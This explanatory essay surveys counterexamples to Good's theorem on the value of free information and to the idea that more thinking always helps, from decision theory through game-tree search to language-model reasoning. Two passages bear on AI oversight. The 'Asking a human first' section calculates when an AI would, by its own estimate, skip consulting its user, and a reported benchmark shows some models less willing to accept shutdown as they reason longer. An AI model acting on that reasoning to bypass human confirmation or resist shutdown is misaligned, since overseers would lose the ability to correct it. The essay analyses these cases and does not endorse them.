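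Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, consider an offer to spoil a detective novel, much like Bostrom's example. They reply that this information isn't free in Good's sense. Good assumed that each act has the same outcomes whether or not the agent learns anything first, but reading the novel is a different experience for someone who already knows the ending.

That seems right, and it does little damage to the theorem, because even someone who has never heard of Good can see what the passenger loses. The reply would be worthless if people gave it every time an agent refused information. As Bradley and Steele point out, if free information were defined as whatever an agent wouldn't pay to avoid, the rule against paying to avoid it would rule nothing out.

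Schwarz finds a further problem in how Good's proof represents spoilers. If the butler did it, the play would still be very good for the passenger, because the butler's guilt spoils nothing until the passenger knows about it. To represent the harm, the proof has to describe what the passenger learns as "the butler did it, and I know it". But a list of such results leaves out the case in which the passenger stays ignorant, and Good's proof needs a list that covers every case. Schwarz thinks that realistic learning never fits the proof exactly, for the same reason. The mismatch matters only when being informed itself affects how things turn out.

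### When looking changes the odds

Act-state independence fails most simply when a test damages the thing it tests. Suppose a walker thinks a torch has a 0.75 chance of lasting through a night walk. The walk is worth 1 if the torch lasts and 0 if it doesn't, and staying home is worth 0.3. Without a test, the walker goes and expects 0.75. A test would show whether the torch would last, but it would also drain the battery, lowering the chance to 0.60. The walker would then go only if the torch passed, and could expect 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.72.

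The test leaves the walker 0.03 worse off. Draining the battery loses 0.15, and once it is drained, the information is worth 0.12. The harm again comes from a hidden side effect of the test, not from the information itself.

The harm is harder to identify when looking does not affect the states but is evidence about them. In these cases, decision theorists disagree about how to value an act. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so an act can count as good because it would be good news. Schwarz gives counterexamples to Good's theorem under both theories.

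In one, an agent is about to choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that the agent wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely.

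If the agent doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and will take the black box. By the probabilities it holds before looking, the black box is worth only 50 cents, so under causal decision theory it should not look. It should not look under evidential decision theory either, because looking is evidence that it will get $1, and not looking is evidence that it will get $2. The agent loses because it learns that it is the kind of agent that looks, regardless of what it learns about the weather.

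The two theories differ on Newcomb's problem. This is the earlier game, in which a predictor rewards agents it expects to leave $1,000 behind, but the box that may hold the $1 million is now opaque. Schwarz adds an offer to look inside that box before choosing, which the predictor took into account. An agent that looks will take both boxes, because it will see that this gets it $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

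Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, refusing to look and taking one box is worth $990,000, while looking and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant. An agent that follows causal decision theory would take both boxes whether or not it looks, so it neither gains nor loses by looking.

Causal decision theory has its own difficulty in another of Schwarz's cases. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to pick when it has no evidence either way. Without evidence, the agent can expect to get the dollar. Someone offers it a note that identifies the box with the money with 90% accuracy. An agent that reads the note will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

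Good's proof assumed that acts and states are independent, so none of this refutes it. Skyrms tried to extend the proof to causal decision theory by letting the states describe what each act would cause, but Schwarz suspects that the extension is fallacious. His own reconstruction requires that the choice to look not affect the facts the agent could learn. It also requires that, if a fact is true, whether the agent has learned it not change how likely each act is to bring a given payoff. Reading a thermometer normally meets both conditions. They may fail when somebody has already acted on a prediction about the agent, as the driver does with Parfit's hitchhiker.

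### Learning that widens a range of probabilities

The next case concerns an agent with too little evidence to give every state an exact probability, and it involves no predictor or spoiled pleasure. Many philosophers think that such an agent should have a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function gives exact probabilities, but these differ from one function to another. When the agent learns something, it conditionalises every function on what it has learned.

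Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent knows nothing about how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white.

However the marbles are divided between the urns, the chance of black before the toss is exactly 0.5, because a surplus in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. All the committee members agree on this, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Suppose the agent then learns that the toss selected urn X. Some members think X has only black marbles, some think it has none, and others think it has a mix. The probability of black now ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. The same would have happened with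 urn Y. This is called dilation: learning turns an exact probability, or a narrow range, into a wider range.

A cautious agent might follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. After learning the urn, the agent won't bet, since betting might be worth −1 and not betting is worth 0. If it doesn't learn the urn, it will bet, with an expected utility of 1. It knows all this in advance, so it would give up any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin toss selected.

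Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, give a more familiar example. A doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which parts or by how much. Suppose a third of such patients have tuberculosis. If the doctor ignores the address, they diagnose flu and are wrong a third of the time. If they instead update every probability function consistent with what they know on the address, they can no longer say anything about the chance of tuberculosis. A doctor following the maximin rule would then toss a coin and be wrong half the time.

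Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the doctor knows nothing about how addresses relate to the disease, no rule for using the address has a better worst case than ignoring it. Hearing the address therefore does no harm if the doctor keeps to the diagnosis that was best beforehand. Updateless choice would have the same effect.

A single probability function doesn't fully protect the doctor if they chose it for convenience. Suppose 45% of patients have tuberculosis, and the doctor starts by treating every possible relationship between two neighbourhoods and the two diseases as equally likely. If one earlier patient from a neighbourhood had tuberculosis, then by Grünwald and Halpern's formula the doctor's probability that the next patient from there has it rises to 52%, enough to change the diagnosis. If the neighbourhood makes no difference, the doctor will be wrong 55% of the time instead of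 45%. Good's theorem still guarantees an improvement on average, but the average uses starting probabilities that the doctor has little reason to trust.

Bradley and Steele answer the obvious defence of free information, which is to blame the maximin rule. They explain why Good's theorem doesn't imply that the committee should look, even though every member has exact probabilities. By the theorem, each member would benefit from learning if that member alone made the later choice, but the committee will make it and may outvote that member.

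They propose a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member agrees that another is better. After learning the urn, the committee may then bet or not bet. A member who thinks all the black marbles are in X considers what might happen:

| Committee's later choices | Value to this member |
|---|---|
| Bets only if the urn is X | 1.5 |
| Bets in both cases | 1 |
| Never bets | 0 |
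| Bets only if the urn is Y | −0.5 |

Staying ignorant is worth 1, minus whatever the agent pays for it. That is within the range from −0.5 to 1.5, so neither course is definitely better for this member. Bradley and Steele prove that the same is true in general. For each member, the later choices that the committee might make include the ones that are best by that member's probabilities, and by Good's theorem those are at least as good as staying ignorant. Bradley and Steele's rule therefore never requires an agent to refuse free information.

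It does allow the agent to refuse, and even to pay to do so. Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), in a passage that Neth quotes, knew of only one theory that forbids such payments, and it gives the agent a single, well-behaved probability function. The defence therefore succeeds against the claim that an agent with a set of probabilities must sometimes refuse to learn. But it is little help in predicting what such an agent will do, since the agent may rationally either learn or refuse.

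### Caring about risk

Expected utility theory lets an agent dislike risk only by giving less value to each further dollar. Some decision theorists think this is too restrictive, and often cite a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and four options pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
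| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. With B they would probably win nothing, so they try for the larger prize, while D guarantees a million that they don't want to risk. This combination is inconsistent with expected utility theory. Under its independence axiom, an outcome common to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D, so only the other tickets should matter. On those, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

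The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits both preferences. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A more cautious agent might use r(p) = p².

Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million utility 2. With r(p) = p², A is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and B is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent prefers A. C is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 and D is worth 1, so it prefers D.

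Before choosing between C and D, the agent can find out for free whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, both options pay a million. If it isn't, C gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is now worth about 1.65, so the agent will choose C. So an agent that looks ends up with the payoffs of C, which it values at 0.9901 beforehand. It should be willing to give up almost 0.01 in value to stay ignorant and keep D.

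Ahmed and Salow show that the trouble doesn't depend on these numbers. Once the agent knows that the ticket is 11 or lower, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. It must then rank A against B as it ranks C against D, so in one of the two problems it will be at least willing to take the option it rejected before. The economist Peter Wakker had shown in 1988 that breaking the independence axiom leads agents to refuse free information, and concluded that breaking it is irrational.

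Ahmed and Salow doubt that this settles the matter. Evidence can move an agent's probabilities away from the truth as well as towards it. Expected utility theory implies that the possible gains always make up for this danger, but someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may disagree. Insisting that a rational agent must want free evidence assumes the point in dispute.

A bookmaker who knew the agent's preferences could charge it a dollar to withhold the news about the ticket. Defenders of these preferences answer that such bookmakers hardly exist, and that the agent isn't wasting its dollar, since it could never have looked and still kept D. Expected utility theory also has strange consequences. If someone values each further dollar less and always refuses a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the theory implies that they must also refuse an even chance of losing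 $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Whether the agent refuses to look depends on what it would do afterwards. Ahmed and Salow imagine that the agent can program a computer to choose for it, using any rule for the different tickets. The computer can't make the agent worse off, because the agent could program it to take D in every case. Nor could the news harm an agent that could commit itself to D in the same way. The agent's problem resembles that of Strotz's impatient planner, except that the agent's attitude to risk never changes.

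The charge of irrationality is therefore weaker here than Wakker thought. But according to Neth, even Buchak regards the refusal of free information as a serious drawback of the theory. Bradley and Steele also consider it an advantage that their permissive rule never requires such refusals, whereas theories without the independence axiom sometimes do.

### An unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow have another counterexample, in which the agent maximises expected utility and has exact probabilities. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

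The person can buy either of two bets for 60 cents. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, they think odd and even are equally likely, so each bet is worth 50 cents to them and they buy neither. If they look when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even. They now think even has a probability of two thirds, so they buy the even bet and lose, because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even position, they buy the odd bet and lose that too. They can work out beforehand that they will certainly lose 60 cents if they look.

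Ahmed and Salow argue that the person can't notice which bet they are inclined to buy and then buy the other, because someone who has learned "52, 53 or 54" doesn't know that this is what they have learned. If they knew, they could infer that the hand was at 53.

They also describe a version in which noticing one's own inclination wouldn't help. When the hand is at an odd position, the person gets a slightly longer look, enough to see exactly where it is, but can't tell that the look was longer. The person then favours the odd bet wherever the hand is, gaining 40 cents half the time and losing 60 cents the other half, for an average loss of 10 cents.

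These results depend on how a glance changes the person's probabilities. If it left them 80% confident in the right position and 10% confident in each neighbouring one, they would buy the winning bet. With suitable prices, the problem arises whenever the glance gives each neighbouring position a probability above 25%. Ahmed and Salow suggest such probabilities would be reasonable for someone who had often guessed the position, been right one time in three and never been out by more than one.

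The clock example shows that Good's theorem depends on the view that people can always tell what evidence they have, which is disputed, though many philosophers would accept it. The problem is less serious for an agent that can record its observations. If a camera prints "53", the agent can conditionalise on the fact that the camera printed "53". The camera may be inaccurate, but Good's proof applies again because the possible printouts are mutually exclusive and the agent can tell which one it got.

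### Doubting one's own reasoning

Neth still assumes expected utility, exact probabilities and clear evidence, and changes only what the agent believes about itself. Ann will bet on the second of two coin tosses, and can see the first before choosing her bet. The coin may be biased, but she doesn't know which way. She currently thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second has a two-thirds chance of landing heads too, and likewise for tails.

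Ann can decline to bet, which is worth $0, or bet on either side. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large bet wins $2 or loses $10. Without seeing the first toss, she can't expect to gain from any of these bets. If she sees it and conditionalises, she will make the small bet on the side that came up, which has an expected value of a third of a dollar. She won't make the large bet, because its expected value is −$2.

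But Ann suspects that she might overreact. If one toss made her 95% sure of the next, the large bet would look better to her than the small one. Let ε be the probability that she reacts in this way. Seeing the first toss is then worth

(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

which is negative if ε is greater than one seventh. Ann should then refuse to look, although the toss is relevant and seeing it is free. She may in fact be a perfect reasoner who would never have overreacted, since the calculation uses only her doubt.

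Neth proves that any such doubt is enough to make free information harmful in some possible decision. The proof uses a bet on which the agent's present and future selves would disagree. Suppose Ann thinks that certain evidence should raise her probability for some event to 0.60, but that it might raise it to 0.65. A bet that wins 3 if the event happens and loses 5 if it doesn't is worth −0.2 at the first probability and 0.2 at the second. If this bet is her only alternative to doing nothing, the evidence can't help her and might lead her to accept a bad bet. The proof assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best. On that assumption, Neth also proves that doubt about her own updating can never make information more valuable to her.

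Neth argues that it would be unreasonable for Ann to rule out overreacting to the coin toss. She might have a stroke, or learn that she had taken a drug that impairs reasoning. If she began by giving such failures a probability of zero, then as long as she conditionalised, no evidence could make her take them seriously. A defender of Good's theorem might say that Ann is irrational because overreacting is a mistake, but she hasn't made that mistake. An agent can also intend to conditionalise without being sure of succeeding, just as a runner can plan to finish a race without being sure of finishing.

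Neth thinks this kind of doubt explains some ordinary behaviour. People may skip a medical test because they fear that a small change in the result would frighten them into unnecessary treatment. Teachers hide students' names so that an earlier grade won't influence them too much, and investors avoid checking their shares every day. Someone may also refuse to listen to a manipulative person who says only true things. Neth doesn't claim to have excluded other explanations, such as a dislike of bad news.

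Neither of the usual defences works well here. The information doesn't change the acts or their payoffs, as a spoiler does when it makes a play less enjoyable, and Ann is maximising expected utility. The theorem still holds for an agent that is certain it will conditionalise, but no agent whose brain or circuits can malfunction should be completely certain of that.

However, Neth's general proof shows only that for each agent that doubts itself, there is some decision in which it should refuse free information. Such decisions may be rare. In the bet at 3 to 5, an agent with a 1% chance of misjudging the evidence expects to lose only 0.002 by seeing it. In the coin example, Ann should still look if her chance of overreacting is 10%. The more an agent stands to gain from information, the more it can doubt itself before it should refuse.

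### Asking a human first

Neth points out that AI systems can malfunction too, and mentions a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) for ensuring that AI agents always defer to humans. The proposal relies on the value of information never being negative. The idea is that an AI that is unsure what people want can learn something by letting them decide, so it has its own reason to defer.

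Suppose an AI thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being what its user wants. Carrying out the plan is worth 10 if the user wants it and −10 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI asks first, and the user always answers correctly, it will carry out the plan only when the user wants it, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking is therefore worth 4 to the AI.

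Now suppose the AI thinks there is a probability ε that it will misinterpret the answer and do the opposite of what the user said. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

which is less than 2 if ε is greater than 0.4. An AI with that much doubt about its own interpretation would do better, by its own estimate, to go ahead without asking.

If the user holds an off switch and makes the final decision, the AI has no answer to misinterpret. But it has to trust the user's judgement, and Good acknowledged in 1974 that his argument doesn't cover decisions about whether someone else should learn more before choosing. The calculation is the same if ε is the probability that the user decides wrongly.

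A 40% chance of error is large, but the threshold falls as the AI becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 90% sure that the user wants the plan, going ahead is worth 8 and asking is worth 9 − 10ε, so it goes ahead if the chance of error is above 10%. At 99% confidence, the threshold is 1%. With these payoffs, the AI has a reason to ask only if it thinks the plan is more likely to be wrong than the exchange with the user is to go wrong.

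## The view that more thinking can make a limited reasoner worse

Unlike an ideal agent, a bounded agent has to work things out, and thinking for longer can harm it in two ways. The thinking may use up time or money worth more than the improvement in the decision, or it may make the decision itself worse. The first harm is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers only free information. The second is a more serious challenge because it can happen even when thinking uses no time or money.

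### Paying for computation

A player sees a long odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer wins $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1. Standard game theory ignores the effort of computing, so under it the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* that most people would take the $1 once the number got long enough, because the extra dollar wouldn't be worth the computing.

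In their model, an agent chooses a program instead of an act, and pays for running it. The expected utility of a program M is

EU(M) = Σₛ P(s) · U(M(s), s, C(M, s))

where M(s) is the program's answer in state s and C(M, s) is its cost there, in time, memory or anything else the agent cares about. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, apply the model to an agent acting alone. They let the states settle mathematical questions too, such as whether a number is prime or how long a program will run. Some of these states are impossible, since a composite number could not have been prime. But an agent that can't do the arithmetic has to give both answers some probability.

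This lets them define the value of computational information. It is the expected utility of the best program when the agent learns something before choosing, minus the expected utility of the best program when it doesn't:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₘ EU(M | e) − maxₘ EU(M)

The formula has the same form as Good's, with programs in place of acts, so the value can't be negative.

Suppose an agent is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer scores 10, a wrong one −10 and passing 1, and the agent can run any program without penalty until a deadline. If the number is as likely to be prime as not, and the agent knows no good test, it will pass and score 1. Learning a fast, perfect test would raise its score to 10, a gain of 9. If the number is instead picked at random from those below 2⁴⁰, only about 3.7% of which are prime, always answering "not prime" scores about 9.25 on average, and the perfect test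 adds only about 0.75.

In another of their examples, the usual calculation of the value of information gives too low a figure for an agent with limited time. A secret number worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the usual calculation they are worthless. But an agent with time to try about a million combinations is certain to open the safe with those digits and has roughly one chance in a million without them. The 20 digits are therefore worth almost $1,000,000 to that agent.

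Halpern and Pass also define the value of a faster computer as the expected utility gained when every program runs faster. For a lone agent that never prefers a program to run slower, this value can't be negative either. Each program is at least as good as before, so the best one is too. The time thinking takes is a reason to leave some computing power unused, but it gives a lone agent no reason to refuse that power.

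The same reasoning explains why a sensible agent might ignore evidence. Suppose two states are equally likely, a correct guess is worth 1, and each signal is right 80% of the time but takes effort worth 0.03 to absorb. Going with the majority of three signals is right 89.6% of the time, which is worth about 0.81 after subtracting the effort. Using five signals is right 94.2% of the time but is worth only about 0.79. Halpern and Pass suggest that this is one reason people give weight to first impressions. Two people who start with different beliefs and hear the same evidence in the same order may stop listening at different points and end up further apart.

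### When a charge for thinking changes the game

Deducting from players' payoffs for computation can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal probability for each option. Suppose a player loses 1 for using a program that always makes the same choice and 2 for using one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice earns at least as much on average as randomising before deductions, and its deduction is smaller by 1, so neither player will randomise. But if both make fixed choices, at least one could do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria are guaranteed under certain natural conditions, including that randomising itself adds no deduction. Without such conditions, there may be no equilibrium from which to measure the value of an extra ability.

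Penalizing computation can also create an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. If the number of rounds is known and computation carries no penalty, both players defect throughout. Now suppose both play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. A player can gain 2 by defecting in the final round, but has to count rounds to know when that is. If the players discount the future by 10% per round, a gain of 2 in round 100 is worth about 0.00006 at the start. If the penalty for the memory needed to count is larger than that, counting isn't worthwhile, and both players cooperate to the end.

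The limited machines in Neyman's theorem cooperate because they can't carry out the profitable deviation, whereas these players could but have no reason to. If using memory carried no penalty, they would count the rounds and go back to defecting in every one. Removing the penalty would therefore lower each player's payoff by 6 per round. As in Osborne's game, the harm comes from the other player's response.

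### Searching deeper and playing worse

Thinking can also do harm even when it uses up no time or other resources and no one else reacts to it. The best-studied cases come from programs that play board games. Such a program usually can't follow every line of play to the end, so it looks ahead a fixed number of moves and estimates how good each resulting position is for it. It then works backwards, assuming it will pick the move with the highest value on its own turns and the opponent will pick the move with the lowest. A program that uses this method, called minimax, plays perfectly if its estimates are correct.

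Programmers long assumed that looking further ahead improves the choice of move. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently found infinitely many games in which it makes the choice worse, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, show where the damage occurs. Suppose a player has two moves in each position, and the program misjudges any position as won or lost 10% of the time. It can estimate the current position directly, or estimate the positions one move later and take the better of the two:

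| The player's two moves | True status | The search is wrong if | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | Won | It misjudges both | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | Won | It misjudges only the winning move | 9% |
| Both lose | Lost | It misjudges either | 19% |

If the player has a winning move, searching is more accurate than estimating the position directly. In a lost position, searching nearly doubles the error, because one mistaken estimate is enough to make the position look won. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high, and taking the minimum favours those that are too low.

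These errors can build up as the program works back through the moves. Suppose every won position has exactly one winning move and the errors are independent. A program that directly estimates the two positions it could move to will choose correctly 90% of the time. If it looks one move further, this falls to 86%, and with each additional move it falls again, to 83%, 77% and 73%.

The best-known example is a game invented by Judea Pearl. It starts with a board on which each square holds a random 1 or 0. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, one cutting vertically and the other horizontally. The last square decides the winner. An obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the remaining 1s.

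Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a program using this estimate picks the right move when one of two moves wins and the other loses. With 14 moves left, the program is right 60% of the time if it looks one move ahead, but 50% of the time, no better than chance, if it looks 12 moves ahead. If it looks 13 moves ahead, it plays perfectly. The program chooses worse when it looks 12 moves ahead than when it looks one move ahead, even though the estimates are much more accurate towards the end of the game.

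### Why chess programs mostly escape

In chess and draughts, programs that search deeper almost always play better. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) used simulated games to study why deeper search improves play in some games and worsens it in others, and they found three main factors. Deeper search is more likely to worsen play when each position offers many moves, because the program has more estimates from which to pick a mistaken one. It is also more likely to do so when the estimates can take only a few values, because the program then can't tell a slightly better position from a slightly worse one, and when positions close together in the game have unrelated values.

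In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, because a player who is a queen ahead will still be a queen ahead after most moves. Nau tested the effect of this similarity by changing how Pearl's board is filled, so that each move shifts a running total up or down by one and the final total decides the winner. Neighbouring positions then have similar values. With 14 moves left, looking one move ahead gave the right choice 88% of the time, and looking 12 moves ahead raised this to 98%.

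Some chess games also end early, and a search that finds a checkmate doesn't have to estimate its value. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two ways of estimating positions. Deeper search made its play worse when it could detect a win only at the end of the game, but not when it could detect wins earlier. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argue that lower error in deeper searches is enough to remove the problem, whatever else is true of the game. Pearl's game shows that better estimates near the end don't guarantee this.

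Nau and colleagues found that even in chess, looking further ahead made the choice worse in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in two endgames, although it helped overall. The figure was 19.7% in the 8-puzzle, in which one person slides numbered tiles into order, so the effect doesn't require an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* calls the effect a practical problem for programs that find routes, and Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study that found some degree of it in over 90% of the route-finding problems it considered.

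Monte Carlo tree search, a newer method made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, explores one new position at a time, returning more often to moves that have done well so far. It scores each move by averaging the estimates of the positions explored after it. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) prove in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that this method can also get worse with more searching, even if it correctly judges whether each position it visits is won or lost.

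Their proof concerns games in which every won position has exactly one winning move. Suppose each position has two moves, and the program compares a winning move with a losing one. Immediately after the winning move, 100% of positions are won for the program, compared with 0% after the losing move. One level deeper, the shares are 100% and 50%, and at the next level they are 50% and 25%. The gap halves at each level while the number of positions doubles. If the program explores widely, the deepest levels dominate its averages, and the two moves begin to look the same.

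The proof requires a very strong preference for exploring, but in experiments with up to 100,000 rounds of search, the effect appeared with a much weaker one. It almost disappeared in games where each alternative to the winning move had only a 50% chance of losing. Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to judge moves in real chess and found that in 40–50% of the positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. They did not test whether Monte Carlo search gets worse in real chess, and they found few signs of the effect in Pearl's original game.

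### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. More reasoning usually improves the answers, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which it makes them worse in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They tested nine models. In some tests, they asked a model for different amounts of reasoning. In others, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the answers that had shorter reasoning with those that had longer reasoning.

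| Task | Change as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% correct to 85–90%; DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant computer code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; OpenAI's o3 improved when asked to reason more |
| Predict a student's grade from their habits | Claude Opus 4 and some other models made larger errors; most others showed no clear trend |
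| Solve logic puzzles with many clues | Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 did worse in their longer answers; results were mixed when the researchers set the length |
| Say whether it would accept being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 47% of the time, down from 60%; o3 accepted 76%, up from 72% |

A typical counting question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. When the models reasoned for longer, they often reached the simple answer and then went back to the probabilities. On the grades task, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with more reasoning its predictions depended more on sleep and stress. Giving the models a few students' actual grades largely corrected this. The question about being switched off has no correct answer, so the change in responses is a safety concern but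 isn't evidence of worse reasoning.

The largest drop, from 70% to 30%, comes from comparing short and long answers to the same questions. This comparison can't show that length caused the mistakes, since a confused model may also write more. DeepSeek R1 showed no such drop when the researchers asked it for more reasoning. The drop in Claude Opus 4's counting accuracy is stronger evidence because it appeared under both methods.

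Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning got longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the gains and losses from longer reasoning on 60 problems from a hard mathematics competition. They cut off a model's reasoning at a set length, or added the word "Wait" if it began to finish early. One version of DeepSeek R1 got 28.2% right with 500 tokens of reasoning, 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000. With 16,000, its score fell by about one percentage point, to 54.9%.

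Zhou and colleagues also tracked when individual answers changed. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On a second set of problems, they put this threshold at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest and 8,000 for the hardest. However, the competition figures are inconsistent. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues count 61 changes to a wrong answer and 43 to a right one, but accuracy rises from 53.8% to 54.9%. The thresholds are therefore less certain than the general pattern, in which returns shrink and eventually turn slightly negative.

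Forcing a model to keep reasoning can do much more damage. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, also added "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. In one test, a small model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with nearly 16,000. They found that the extra reasoning made the model's answers more varied. Some variety helps if the first answer is likely to be wrong, but with too much, the model replaces good answers too.

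Longer reasoning greatly improves these models' performance on most hard problems, but worsens it on easy or misleading questions and when the reasoning becomes extremely long. Developers have since released stronger models, which may not have the same weaknesses.

### Knowing when to stop

A program that has searched further still has its earlier estimate and could go back to it. In the example with a 10% error rate, it could keep the direct estimate of a lost position and use the search everywhere else. Minimax can't do this because it treats every estimate as true. An agent that knew how reliable the estimates were and conditionalised on them would lose nothing by having more of them. This is again Skyrms's condition that thinking is safe for an agent that correctly judges how far to trust the result.

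Zuckerman and colleagues built a program to make this judgement. It tracks each value and its likely error, and ignores the result of a search if a direct estimate would be more reliable. They tested it on Pearl's game with estimates that were wrong 20% of the time. At a depth of seven moves, it made over 20% more correct choices than minimax, and its play no longer got markedly worse with depth.

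But the program needs a figure for its own error rate, and its calculation treats the errors as independent, which they often aren't. It also can't use the standard shortcut of skipping lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, because it needs those lines to calculate the errors. In a game where deeper search is always better, Zuckerman and colleagues expect it to be at a serious disadvantage to an ordinary program, which can search further in the same time.

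Some warning signs appear when a language model is about to make its answer worse. Zhou and colleagues looked for hesitant phrases, falling confidence and repeated changes of answer. A detector that combined these signs caught 80% of the harmful changes, and about 76% of its alarms were correct. Ghosal and colleagues doubt that any rule can reliably tell a model when to stop thinking. They propose dividing the same number of tokens among several separate attempts and taking the most common answer, which raised accuracy by up to 22% compared with one long attempt.

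Deciding when to stop thinking also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. Halpern and Pass avoid this regress by counting the effort of running a program against an agent, but not the effort of choosing the program. For any particular number, there is a program that instantly prints the correct answer when asked whether that number is prime. An agent that could choose its program effortlessly after seeing the number would never need to compute anything. They therefore usually assume that the agent chooses its program before seeing the problem, and they acknowledge that working out how well a program is likely to do "itself involves computation".

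In practice, an agent can end the regress by following a fixed rule and accepting some mistakes. Suppose that thinking longer improves half of its decisions by 0.2 and makes the other half worse by 0.1. Thinking longer every time gains 0.05 on average, while doing so only where it helps would gain 0.1. If the effort of telling the two kinds of decision apart lowers the average by more than 0.05, the agent should always think longer, even though it knows this will make half of its decisions worse. I. J. Good made a similar point in 1952, fifteen years before his note on free information. In a remark that Halpern and Pass quote, he wrote that because of the cost of computing, "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred".

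Halpern and Pass argue that a model can ignore the effort of choosing a program when players have enough experience to know how each program behaves. A chess program's developers, for example, can test it at many search depths and then set it to the best one. An agent that has just changed how it thinks has no such experience, and its old rule for when to stop thinking may no longer suit it.

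## The view that an AI would hold back from improving itself

An agent that changes how it thinks may also change what it wants. Omohundro took this as a reason for AI systems to modify themselves carefully. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks it would stop most of them from modifying themselves at all until they had solved the alignment problem, which people haven't solved either. He doesn't dispute that greater capability is useful, but argues that the modified system might use it to pursue different goals.

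### The AI's own alignment problem

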